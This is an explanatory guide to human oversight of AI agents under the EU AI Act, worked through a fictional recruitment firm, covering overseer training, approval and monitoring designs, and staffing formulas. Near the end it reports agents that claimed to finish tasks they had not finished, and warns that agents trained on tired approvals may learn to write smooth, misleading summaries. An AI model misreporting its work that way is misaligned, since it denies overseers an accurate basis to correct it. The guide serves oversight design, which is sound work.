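The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend money to. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done an adding task and played a game that measured whether they paid back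 money. In most cases, the professionals earned more for a better choice.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups: 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

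People given the discriminatory AI followed its advice just as often as the other group followed the fair AI's. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode its advice in favor of their own preferences. A European Commission summary (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The study shows that a warning is not enough, but it did not measure how much the warning helped, because no group used the generic AI without one. Participants also had an incentive to ignore the warning. In the researchers' own checks, the generic hiring model was right 91.3% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, so following the discriminatory advice could benefit them. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.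 They also asked for better guidance on when to override. This suggests that part of the problem was how they understood their job, which a lesson on automation bias would not have changed.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment in which 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI models that favoured candidates of particular races. Participants' choices mirrored the AI's bias, but the bias in their choices fell by 13% among those who first took an implicit association test, which is designed to reveal subconscious bias, according to an article in the trade magazine HRD, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Such a test costs little and is worth adding to a training course. But most of the bias remained, and one experiment does not show that the effect would last through months of shifts.

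Overseers may benefit from practising on real mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training were better at finding errors later, but they also note that training has had inconsistent benefits across studies. Overseers can also judge a case before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer cannot sway them. Making people take time to think before they decide seems to help in part, but they like the system less.

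General AI literacy courses have the weakest evidence behind them. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 calls for. Employers mostly teach staff how to use AI productively rather than how it fails, and the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public. A deployer therefore has to measure what its own overseers can do instead of relying on a course's reputation.

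### A training plan for the recruitment firm

The plan below is for the invented recruitment firm, and its times and pass marks are assumptions.

| Stage | Content | Time | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | 40 old applications, judged without the agents' output | Half a day | Agree with a panel of senior recruiters on at least 34 |
| Course | The four areas of the competence profile, past errors, drills on a test copy | 3 days | Complete every drill without help |
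| Supervised practice | Work beside a qualified overseer, including two nights | 10 shifts | Written approval from the supervisor |
| Final test | Two sets of 40 applications with the agents' decisions shown, 10 of them wrong in each set | Half a day per set | In each set, find at least 8 errors and overturn no more than 3 correct decisions |
| Refreshers | New errors, changes to the agents, repeated drills | Half a day every three months | Repeat the final test once a year |

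The entry test comes first because three days are enough to learn the agents but not to learn recruitment. During supervised practice, trainees should write down their own decision on each case before looking at the agent's. The firm shouldn't count them as overseers until they pass the final test, even if it is short of people for a night shift.

The final test has two pass marks because some overseers accept whatever the agents decide, while others overturn good decisions, as some professionals did with the fair AI in the Joint Research Centre's study. If the test counted only missed errors, a candidate could pass by rejecting everything.

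Ten errors are too few to judge someone reliably, which is why there are two sets. If all the errors are equally hard, a candidate who finds 60% of errors on average has about a 17% chance of finding eight or more out of ten, but only about a 3% chance of doing so in both sets. A candidate who finds 90% on average would still fail at least one set about 14% of the time, so the firm should let people who narrowly fail try again with new cases.

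A quarter of the decisions in the test are wrong, probably far more than in daily work, and candidates know to look for errors. A good result therefore shows that a candidate can recognise mistakes, but not that they will still be looking for them at the end of a quiet shift. The firm would need to plant test cases in live work to find that out.

Each overseer needs 14.5 working days in total before working a first shift alone. To have a full team by 2 December 2027, the firm should start by early autumn, since some candidates will fail. The firm will have no qualified overseers to supervise the first group, so senior recruiters and the vendor's trainers could supervise it together while the agents run only during office hours.

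If the vendor replaces the underlying model or gives the agents a new tool, the firm should hold a refresher before the change goes live instead of waiting for the next quarter, because the agents may stop making the errors overseers have learned to spot and start making others. The Bundesnetzagentur advises companies to record the type, content and length of all training and who took part. For overseers, the firm should also keep test results, since attending training does not prove that someone can do the job.

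### Keeping skills that the agents have taken over

An overseer who passes the test in 2027 may do worse in 2029. Recruiters used to learn and maintain their judgment by doing the screening that the agents now do. As the agents improve, overseers also see fewer errors and so get less practice at recognising them.

Overseers' attention can also fade. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational for them to spend their time on something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can become what researchers cited by Sterz and colleagues call "learned carelessness". Reminders and planted errors may restore attention, but they cannot supply knowledge that an overseer has lost or never had.

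Companies can also lose these skills by dismissing the people who have them. McClune describes senior employees who lost their jobs during the rush to adopt AI and now supervise the software that replaced them, often as contractors at a higher rate. She cites a prediction by the research company Gartner that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the employees replaced by AI. This suggests that some employers are getting rid of expertise they will need again, though it does not measure how fast skills fade.

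The recruitment firm can have each overseer screen 20 applications a week without seeing the agents' output. At six minutes each, this takes two hours, or 5% of a 40-hour week. The screening keeps the overseers in practice, and comparing their decisions with the agents' may reveal errors that nobody had thought to look for.

The firm also needs future overseers. If it stops hiring junior recruiters because the agents do their work, it will have nobody to promote in a few years. It could keep some trainee posts where people screen applications themselves for a year before overseeing the agents. The firm should include the extra cost of these posts when it calculates what the agents save.

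## Deciding what people check before, during and after the agents act

Once the recruitment firm has trained its overseers, it has to decide what they should check. A person can set rules before the agents act, approve individual actions, watch the agents live and step in, or review their work afterwards. Each form of oversight works for some actions but fails for others, so most fleets need a mixture.

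The cost comparison below assumes that the firm's 2,000 hourly actions are 1,000 screenings, 400 messages, 400 interview bookings and 200 rejections, and that a recruiter needs six minutes to judge an application properly.

### What each form costs

Standing rules are the limits and permissions that people set before the agents act, and the conditions for escalating a case to a person for a decision. Each rule covers every action of its kind at any hour, so it costs almost nothing per action. The firm does pay for the time senior people spend writing and revising the rules, and for mistakes in cases that nobody foresaw.

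How the firm enforces a rule also matters. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, note that a written instruction to the model makes a breach less likely but cannot prevent one. Withholding a permission can, but permissions don't depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, the firm may want its agents to read applicants' health information and to email client companies, but never to email a client straight after reading health information. To enforce that, separate software has to check each proposed action against the agent's earlier steps. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops such software, but the distinction between these methods holds whoever supplies the software.

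Approval means that the agent waits until a person says yes. At six minutes each, approving the 200 hourly rejections would keep 20 recruiters busy at every hour, day and night, and they may still miss many mistakes. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with a long record to read and little time may approve the action without checking it properly. The mistake may also lie in an earlier step. If an agent compared a nurse with the wrong job description, the rejection letter will still look normal.

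Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a gate if nothing happens without their approval, and a switch if they can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. Giving someone thirty seconds to veto an action is therefore not the same as asking for approval, because the action goes ahead if that person is looking elsewhere. The recruitment firm is bound by both the GDPR and the AI Act. Many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a gate in each decision, whereas Baum and Laux argue that the overseer under the AI Act is a switch, who must be ready and able to interrupt. A recruiter who approves rejections all day has become part of the process, so the firm should have another overseer check how that recruiter decides.

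Live monitoring requires someone's attention for as long as the agents run. It works only if that person can understand what the agents are doing and intervene in time. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which is too fast for anyone to correct, although people can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. An overseer at the recruitment firm cannot follow individual cases when the agents take 2,000 actions an hour, but can watch totals, such as the number of rejections per occupation, and open the cases behind an unusual figure.

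Review afterwards is the easiest form to schedule, because reviewers can work office hours and check only a sample. Checking 5% of a day's 4,800 rejections would take 24 hours of work, or three eight-hour shifts. A review can change how the agents behave later and lead the firm to repair some of the mistakes they have already made, but it cannot prevent those mistakes. Kaptein and colleagues note that it may also be the only option for a deployer whose vendor supplies logs but no way to intercept an action. The firm should find out whether it can intercept actions before it signs the contract.

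Whether an action has already taken effect matters more than when the review takes place. If the agents prepare rejections overnight and a recruiter checks them before they go out, Baum and Laux classify this as live oversight with a delay, because the recruiter can still change the outcome.

### Sorting the actions

The AI Act does not generally require a person to approve actions beforehand. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the form of oversight needed depends on the risks that remain after other safeguards, except for biometric identification, where the Act sets a two-person check. The paper considers review after an action insufficient on its own if the action is irreversible and this leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

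That suggests sorting actions by three questions:

1. Can the firm undo the action, and at what cost?
2. How much does it affect a person?
3. How soon would harm follow?

The first question is whether anyone can reverse the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) explains that this does not depend on who authorises it. For example, a letter that a manager approved is as hard to recall as one that an agent sent alone.

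The second question determines how much checking is worth paying for, and the third determines how soon it must happen. If the firm can easily undo an action and harm would take days, rules and a daily review will usually be enough. If an action seriously affects someone and the firm cannot undo it, a person should normally decide whether to allow it before it takes effect. Where harm is minor but immediate, neither a daily review nor an approval queue makes much sense, so the firm has to rely on good rules and quick alerts.

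For the recruitment agents, the answers might be these:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Effect on the applicant | When harm follows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Yes, until the shortlist closes | Large | Usually after days | Standing rules, daily review of a sample and of results by group |
| Messaging | No, it can only send a correction | Usually small | On sending | Approved wording, escalation of anything unusual, review of a sample |
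| Booking | Yes, until someone else takes the slot | Moderate | Within hours | Standing rules, live alerts, review each morning |
| Rejecting | Only partly | Large | On sending, or when the place goes to someone else | Agent prepares a draft, a person checks before it goes out |

The screening row is the most likely to mislead. The firm can change a score at any time, but it will do so only if someone notices that the score is wrong, and a recruiter may never see an applicant with a low score. The daily review therefore has to include people the agents ranked low, and the firm should not close a shortlist until that review is done.

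For rejections, the main safeguard is that the agent only drafts the decision. Safin and Balta call this write staging. The agent writes to a provisional record, and the action becomes final only when a person or a further step releases it. Until then, an otherwise irreversible action can still be reversed.

Suppose the agents again begin to misread the licence requirement at 3 a.m., and by 9 a.m. there are 1,200 unsent rejections, 60 of them for qualified nurses. A recruiter who reads 60 drafts chosen at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of these nurses, and can then hold the whole batch. This takes six hours, compared with 120 for reading every draft. If only 12 of the rejections were wrong, the chance would fall to about 46%. The firm should sample drafts from every occupation, so that it is more likely to catch a fault confined to one of them. Sampling does not change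 the GDPR position of applicants whose drafts nobody read.

For rejections, the firm needs checkpoints, where the work always pauses, or triggers that do not depend on the agent's own confidence. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints from escalations, where the agent pauses because it is unsure. In one of their worked examples, a public body used software to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. As the software became more accurate, the designers dropped the checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. That was reasonable, since an employee who received the wrong document could pass it on. A rejected applicant cannot correct the mistake in the same way, and the agents that misread the licence requirement were not unsure, so they would not have paused.

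The firm should also check the combination of things each agent does. Nannini and colleagues report a "rule of 2" from the Spanish data protection authority's guidance on agents. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine three things: handling input from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data, and autonomous action that affects individuals. The recruitment agents read documents written by strangers, hold personal data about them and decide who goes forward, so they may well combine all three. If the firm cannot staff the oversight, it can remove one of the three, for example by taking away the agents' power to send rejections.

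### Holding one action while the others continue

Pausing a whole agent for every doubtful action would soon create a queue, which would give the company a reason to ask for fewer checks. Nannini and colleagues therefore propose holding only the risky action and the planned steps that need its result. The control software identifies those steps, suspends them and lets the rest proceed. Once a person has decided, the software rechecks the suspended steps against current conditions before carrying them out.

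At the recruitment firm, an agent might prepare to reject a nurse and offer her interview slot to the next applicant. The software would hold the rejection and the offer but let the agent keep working on a vacancy for an electrician. If a recruiter approved the rejection two hours later, the software would first check whether the nurse had since sent a new document and whether the slot still existed.

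The hard part is knowing which steps are independent. Applicants for the same post compete with one another, so a decision about one can change the outcome for the others. Holding one nurse's rejection while the agents fill the remaining interview slots would give her little real protection. The firm would do better to hold all final steps for that vacancy and let other vacancies proceed. Nannini and colleagues think Article 14 requires the level of oversight to match the risk of each individual action, but they acknowledge that no control software does this yet. A buyer should therefore ask for a demonstration.

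Somebody also has to decide what happens if no one answers. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, includes a purchasing example in which any order above a set value waits up to ten minutes for a person to respond and is refused if nobody does. Refusal is a sensible default for a purchase. It also works when the agent proposes to reject an applicant, because the applicant remains under consideration. If the agent proposes to book an interview, the applicant could lose the slot, so the firm might prefer a provisional reservation. A ten-minute limit also means the firm needs someone who can respond within that time.

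### The argument for setting rules beforehand

The sorting table still leaves most actions without a person looking at them, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that for agents this is unavoidable. Their case for moving much of the work of oversight to the time before the agents act runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent produces a stream of small actions, with no obvious points at which a person decides. Each action may be defensible while their combined effect is harmful.
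2. If people intervene in every action, they defeat the autonomy for which they wanted an agent.
3. If people review only patterns, the agent keeps its autonomy, but they recognise a harmful pattern only after it has formed.
4. To judge a pattern, people need standards, such as their aims, values and professional duties. An agent can respect those standards only if it has them before it starts.
5. Oversight of agents therefore needs a part that people carry out beforehand.

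In one example, an agent manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would never have accepted that result, but could not have seen it from any single refusal.

The remedy is what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, a written and revisable statement of the conditions under which the agent may act. It is wider than a list of prohibitions and has four kinds of content. For the recruitment firm, these could be:

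- **Purposes:** find qualified people for each post, and put a correct decision ahead of a fast one.
- **Limits on authority:** never reject anyone for lack of a licence without consulting the official register.
- **Considerations to weigh:** a career break is not in itself a sign of unreliability.
- **Triggers for escalation:** call an overseer if rejections in any occupation double within an hour.

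People then repeatedly compare what the agents did with the agenda and revise the agenda. To make this possible, the system must be able to represent reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules, keep records that a person can realistically check against the agenda, and put revisions into effect promptly. Baum and colleagues would keep approval, monitoring and review, and use the agenda to determine when a person must step in.

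The second premise is convincing if it concerns every action, but less so if it concerns only a few selected actions. If the firm's recruiters checked all rejections, the agents would still handle 90% of the actions alone. The third premise depends on how fast the harm grows. With a review every two days, the research-group leader would have seen the pattern before the end of the week, and software that counts rejections can reveal a pattern within minutes.

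Agents can also misread rules, as the firm's agents did with the rule about licences in the nurses' case. A better-written agenda might have helped, but the agents could still misread other rules. Baum and colleagues recognise this kind of failure and hold the provider answerable if the deployer did its part. The firm still needs a check outside the agents to catch the error, such as the count of rejections or the sample of drafts.

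### How this fits Articles 14 and 26

Baum and colleagues believe that setting rules beforehand is compatible with Article 14, and they match their requirements for the system to the abilities Article 14(4) lists for overseers. Readable records help overseers understand and monitor the system. An agenda written as reasons helps them interpret its output. The ability to revise the agenda, combined with technical limits and alarms, supports their ability to override or stop the system.

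Under their reading of Article 26, writing the agenda could be part of the deployer's duties to assign oversight and follow the instructions for use. The provider would have to build a system that can follow such an agenda, at least if approval, monitoring and review are not effective enough without one. Whoever writes the standing rules is therefore doing part of the overseer's job. That person should meet the same standards of competence and authority as the recruiter on shift, so the firm should not leave the rules to whichever technician installs the software.

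They leave open whether writing an agenda could be a substantial modification that turns the deployer into a provider. Rules the firm sets through options described in the instructions for use are unlikely to have that effect, because the provider foresaw them. A firm that goes beyond those options should ask the provider first.

One objection the paper considers is that an agenda and a file of inspection reports can create an illusion of control, in which everything looks supervised although nobody has changed anything the agents do. Baum and colleagues admit that their approach does not prevent this and claim only that it makes the pretence easier to detect. A practical sign of it would be rules that have stayed the same through months of reviews.

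Another objection is that luck plays a part, since two equally careful people may write rules for the same task and only one of them happens to cover the case that later goes wrong. Baum and colleagues reply that whoever set the rules must explain any harm within their area of responsibility, even if they were not at fault, but does not deserve blame if there is a good justification or excuse. If a firm treated every gap in the rules as misconduct, soon nobody would be willing to write them. Baum and colleagues also concede that the work takes time and attention, and that a person without support from their organisation will fail at it.

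The most important limit for a deployer is that Baum and colleagues analyse only a single person who directs one or more agents. They exclude cases in which several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge, so their account of responsibility does not yet cover the recruitment firm. At the firm, a manager might write the rules, a client might demand exceptions and a night overseer might have to apply them. Until someone extends the theory, the firm can at least name one owner for each rule and record who may change it.

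They conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent needs rules set beforehand, and present systems cannot reliably follow and record those rules, companies should postpone using such agents. They think the evidence from agents already in use supports this conclusion, citing tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They think whether going ahead would also breach Article 14 depends on the case, because the Act requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk.

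### The assumptions behind Article 14(4)

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more doubtful that the existing text fits. In their view, Article 14(4) rests on the naive assumptions that overseers can make sense of a system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Agents may act too fast and in too many places for overseers to follow. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the event that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which doesn't exist if the agent has done something irreversible. Even where oversight is possible, the resources it requires may cancel out the benefit of using an agent.

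Baum and colleagues agree that people cannot supervise agents by watching them, but they treat this as a reason to interpret Article 14 more broadly. Some of the wording supports that reading, since people can be able to override any decision without having to examine every one.

The critique applies more strongly to some actions than to others. A draft rejection meets both of the article's assumptions because a recruiter can read it and cancel it. A message that has reached an applicant fails the second because the recruiter can no longer cancel it. A provider and deployer can therefore make the assumptions true to some extent by choosing which actions take effect immediately. If they can neither do that nor limit the harm in some other way, the critique still applies, even if they add more overseers.

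Gardhouse and colleagues also find the deployer's duties surprisingly limited. They read the Act as requiring providers to specify oversight measures without clearly obliging deployers to carry them out. That reading is open to challenge, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must contain those measures. A deployer that ignored a measure because of the indirect wording would be taking a considerable risk.

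### Software that watches the agents

Large fleets of agents take so many actions that every operator of one will depend on other software to find the few that need attention. This raises the question of whether that software can itself count as the oversight the Act requires.

Under the Act, only natural persons can be overseers, but software can serve as an oversight measure. The Act's recital on oversight, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions two technical aids. The first is a set of built-in constraints that the system cannot override, such as a program that blocks an action for breaking a rule. The second is a mechanism to "guide and inform" the overseer in deciding whether, when and how to intervene, such as a program that raises an alert.

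The software still matters. Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a person would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose, and that the main task is deciding when to call someone and what to show them. They want those decisions to follow fixed rules, so that the same circumstances always produce the same result and an auditor can reproduce it. A firm that uses a second AI model to judge the first loses some of that certainty, but the second model may detect things that no fixed rule describes, which can be useful provided that a person can examine its reasons.

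An alert counts as human oversight only if it reaches someone who can understand it and act on it in time. Baum and Laux argue more generally that a person must be prepared and able to intervene, not merely hold the right position. If the software detects a surge in rejected nurses at 3:10 a.m. and the message sits in an inbox until nine, the firm has had no human oversight for almost six hours, even though its monitoring worked.

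It is less clear whether natural persons are in control if the software holds back every serious action until morning. There is a fair argument that they are, because people wrote the rules and a person will decide before anyone is harmed. But the agents are still in use during the night, and the rules may not cover everything. The answer probably depends on what the agents can still do before morning, which also affects whether the firm needs someone on duty.

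According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a well-structured record of an agent's actions can serve as evidence of oversight under Article 14 and monitoring under Article 26, but keeping one does not fulfil either duty. A bare log may not even be useful evidence. If it shows that an agent rejected an applicant at 3:14 a.m. but not which requirement the agent applied or who could have stopped it, nobody can tell whether effective oversight of that decision was possible.

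The firm should therefore put a named person in charge of the alert thresholds and have the software record who received each alert and what they decided. If the monitoring software fails, the agents should stop taking the actions that depend on it. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as the only acceptable default where the law requires the control. Overseers should also review a random selection of actions that raised no alert, because otherwise they cannot find out what the software misses.

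## Working out how many agents one person can oversee

Standing rules and alerts determine which of the recruitment firm's 2,000 hourly actions reach a person, and the firm needs enough people to handle those actions. Article 26(2) of the AI Act addresses staffing numbers only through its requirement of "necessary support".

The Act does not define support. It most naturally means what overseers need from their employer beyond their own skill and authority: time for each case, tools that show what an agent did and why, and enough colleagues to share the work. A well-trained recruiter with the power to halt all 200 agents would still fail if they had to review sixty cases an hour alone. Since the Act sets no ratio of people to agents, the firm has to derive one from its own workload and keep the calculation as evidence.

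### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study people controlling several robots have worked on the same problem for more than twenty years. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once the fan-out. They estimate it from the time a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the effort of dealing with it when it needs attention. If the firm measures that effort in minutes, the formula is:

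agents per person = (time an agent runs unattended + time it needs a person) ÷ time it needs a person

Suppose each of the firm's agents runs for 196 minutes and then needs a person for 4. Each cycle lasts 200 minutes, so one person can oversee 200 ÷ 4, or 50 agents, and 200 agents would keep four people fully busy. An agent takes about 33 actions per cycle and escalates one of them, or about 3%. These figures are assumptions, like the others in the example.

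The first quantity is hard to measure. An agent's unattended time clearly ends when it stops to ask a question, but an agent that misreads a licence requirement carries on working, with no clear sign of when its performance became unacceptable. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that speeds towards its target and appears to be making excellent progress, but is driving into a dead end and will have to turn back.

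The second quantity is mostly thinking time. The operator has to choose a robot, understand its situation, plan what it should do and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out more than anything else, and they expect this effort to grow with the number of robots. At the recruitment firm, the four minutes must therefore include reading the job description and finding out what the agent has already done. If the firm measured four minutes in a trial with ten agents per person, the time may rise to five or six minutes with fifty agents.

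Drone researchers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to choose fleet sizes for an experiment, after timing each kind of interaction in preliminary trials. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds, and launching a recharged drone took about 5. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including 5 to grasp the situation. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, which, combined with the interaction times, gives a ceiling of roughly ten drones per pilot. The firm could do the same with its own escalations by timing each type and weighting it by how often it occurs.

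Even a carefully measured result is likely to be too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. As the gap between the two grows, the actual number of robots falls further below the calculated maximum. In an experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated what people achieved. An overseer who expects trouble every hour from an agent that can safely run for three hours will check it more often than necessary.

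### What waiting does to the ceiling

The formula also leaves out the time an agent waits for someone who is busy elsewhere or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add it:

agents per person = time unattended ÷ (time with a person + waiting time) + 1

In a simulation, one operator supervised four drones on a mission against air defences. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could oversee by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. The predicted number still fell by 36% in a highly automated version that called on the operator only for exceptions.

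If the same percentages applied to the recruitment firm, its ceiling of 50 agents per person would drop to 32 or even 17. Nobody has tested that, and operating four drones in a simulated battle is very different from recruiting. The revised formula also counts a drone's waiting time as time the operator spends working on it. That caution makes sense for an aircraft, which keeps flying while it waits, but less sense for a rejection letter that the software is holding. It would be better for the firm to calculate the waits directly.

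### Why four overseers are not enough

Sixty escalations an hour at four minutes each make 240 minutes of work, exactly what four people can do in an hour. Four overseers would keep up only if one case arrived every minute and each took exactly four minutes. In practice, cases bunch together. Overseers cannot save idle minutes for later, so they never catch up after a busy spell and the queue keeps growing.

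Call centres use the Erlang C formula to work out how many people they need to keep such a queue short. In the formula, *a* is the workload, here 4, and *c* is the number of seats, meaning posts with someone on duty in them. The probability that a new case has to wait is:

P = X ÷ (S + X)

where X = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and S = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹ ÷ (c − 1)!

The average wait over all cases is P × handling time ÷ (c − a). With five seats, X is 42.7 and S is 34.3, so P is 42.7 ÷ (42.7 + 34.3), or 55%. The average wait is 0.55 × 4 minutes ÷ 1, or 2.2 minutes.

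| Seats | Time each overseer is busy | Cases that wait | Average wait | Cases that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | Eventually all | Grows without limit | Eventually all |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 2.2 minutes | 4.5%, about 65 a day |
| 6 | 67% | 28% | 0.6 minutes | 0.2%, about 3 a day |
| 7 | 57% | 14% | 0.2 minutes | Almost none |

The last column matters if the software refuses or releases an action when nobody answers within ten minutes. With five seats, the software would decide about 65 cases a day without a person.

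The overseers' workload is a better reason for a sixth seat than the wait for escalated actions, since five seats might be defensible if every such action can safely wait. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Five overseers would be above 70% and six just under it. A seventh would save less than half a minute per case. The firm therefore needs six seats, or about 33 agents per overseer instead of 50.

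The firm should give the daily sample of rejections to other people during office hours, even though the six overseers are idle a third of the time. The sample takes 24 person-hours a day, which would raise the share of time the overseers are busy from two-thirds to 83%.

### When the assumptions fail

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution. It also assumes that any overseer can take any case and that every case stays in the queue until someone takes it. The result is very sensitive to the handling time. With six overseers, raising the average from four minutes to five increases the average wait from 0.6 to 2.9 minutes, and 59% of cases have to wait. If cases averaged six minutes, the time a whole application takes, six overseers would never catch up. The assumed average of four minutes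 holds only if many escalations concern something simpler, such as an unusual message.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because all 200 agents run the same software. Suppose they have trouble with the licence requirement again, but this time they escalate 100 nurses' applications within a few minutes instead of rejecting them. Six overseers can handle 90 cases an hour, but 60 ordinary ones arrive in that time, so the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour and takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to clear. Five overseers would need twice as long, and even ten would need more than an hour.

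Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had such a burst in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came so late that waiting cars added to the congestion. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, said the outage showed that operators' use of remote assistance needs to be regulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

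Waymo's staffing ratio is of little use as a benchmark without knowing how often its vehicles request help, because its remote assistants answer requests and do not watch the vehicles continuously. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, not far from the 50 agents of the fan-out formula. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their vehicles request help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

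Hiring enough overseers to handle the worst burst of escalations would be very expensive. It makes more sense for the software to group 100 escalations about the same licence rule into one problem, which one overseer can investigate while the agents hold all nursing applications.

### How people approve in practice

So far the calculation treats an overseer's work as equally good in the first hour and the sixth. The best recent evidence against this comes from programmers who use Claude Code, a software-writing agent that used to ask permission by default before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless.

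Anthropic, which develops the agent, therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

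The testers had less at stake than an overseer would, because they were not working on their own projects. The company also has a commercial interest in the automated check, which it was making the default. Even so, the gap is large, and adding staff would not close it. Two such testers checking each command independently would have caught only about 25% of the dangerous ones.

At the recruitment firm, an overseer in one of six seats would receive ten cases an hour and reach the fiftieth after five hours. The overseer's attention may last longer than it would with one-click requests, because a four-minute case demands more thought. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, which are smaller decisions. Some of the rejected plans will reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan.

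People also turn off requests that annoy them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An overseer who can change the escalation thresholds without anyone else's approval may be tempted to reduce the number of requests this way near the end of a long night.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

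Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such failures are a predictable effect of the job. (This Mitchell is not the one who studied drones.) They say that overseeing an agent means following its plan, recalling its earlier steps and anticipating what it might do next, while it produces text faster than anyone can read. Under that load, people fall back on quick judgements, such as taking a fluent explanation for a correct one or assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan.

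Over the longer term, overseers' skills also fade, which leaves them least prepared for the rare, difficult cases that require them to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

They add that if a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The recruitment firm can ask its vendor whether it uses overseers' decisions for training and, if so, whether anyone checks those decisions first.

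The evidence in this position paper is uneven. Some of it comes from programmers' accounts of their own boredom, and some from an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Most of it concerns users who supervise an agent while trying to finish their own work. The firm's overseers have no other task, which should spare them part of the problem, but they still face fatigue and the monotony of watching a system that is usually right.

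Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and the organisation. The software could make overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, or prompt them at a critical moment to state which assumption their approval depends on. It could also present finished units of work for review instead of single steps. The organisation could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and divide long or high-stakes work among several overseers. It could also plant known errors in the agents' output. If an overseer misses them, the organisation could give that person a break, a different task or more training.

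Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on the overseer's judgement at that moment, which helps because tired people are often slow to notice that they are tired. But these measures make each seat more expensive, because someone else has to fill it during every break.

The firm could also track whether overseers spend less time per case, disagree with the agents less often or stop asking for more information. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. A measure also loses its value once people work towards it. If the firm rewarded long reviews, overseers could leave cases open without working on them.

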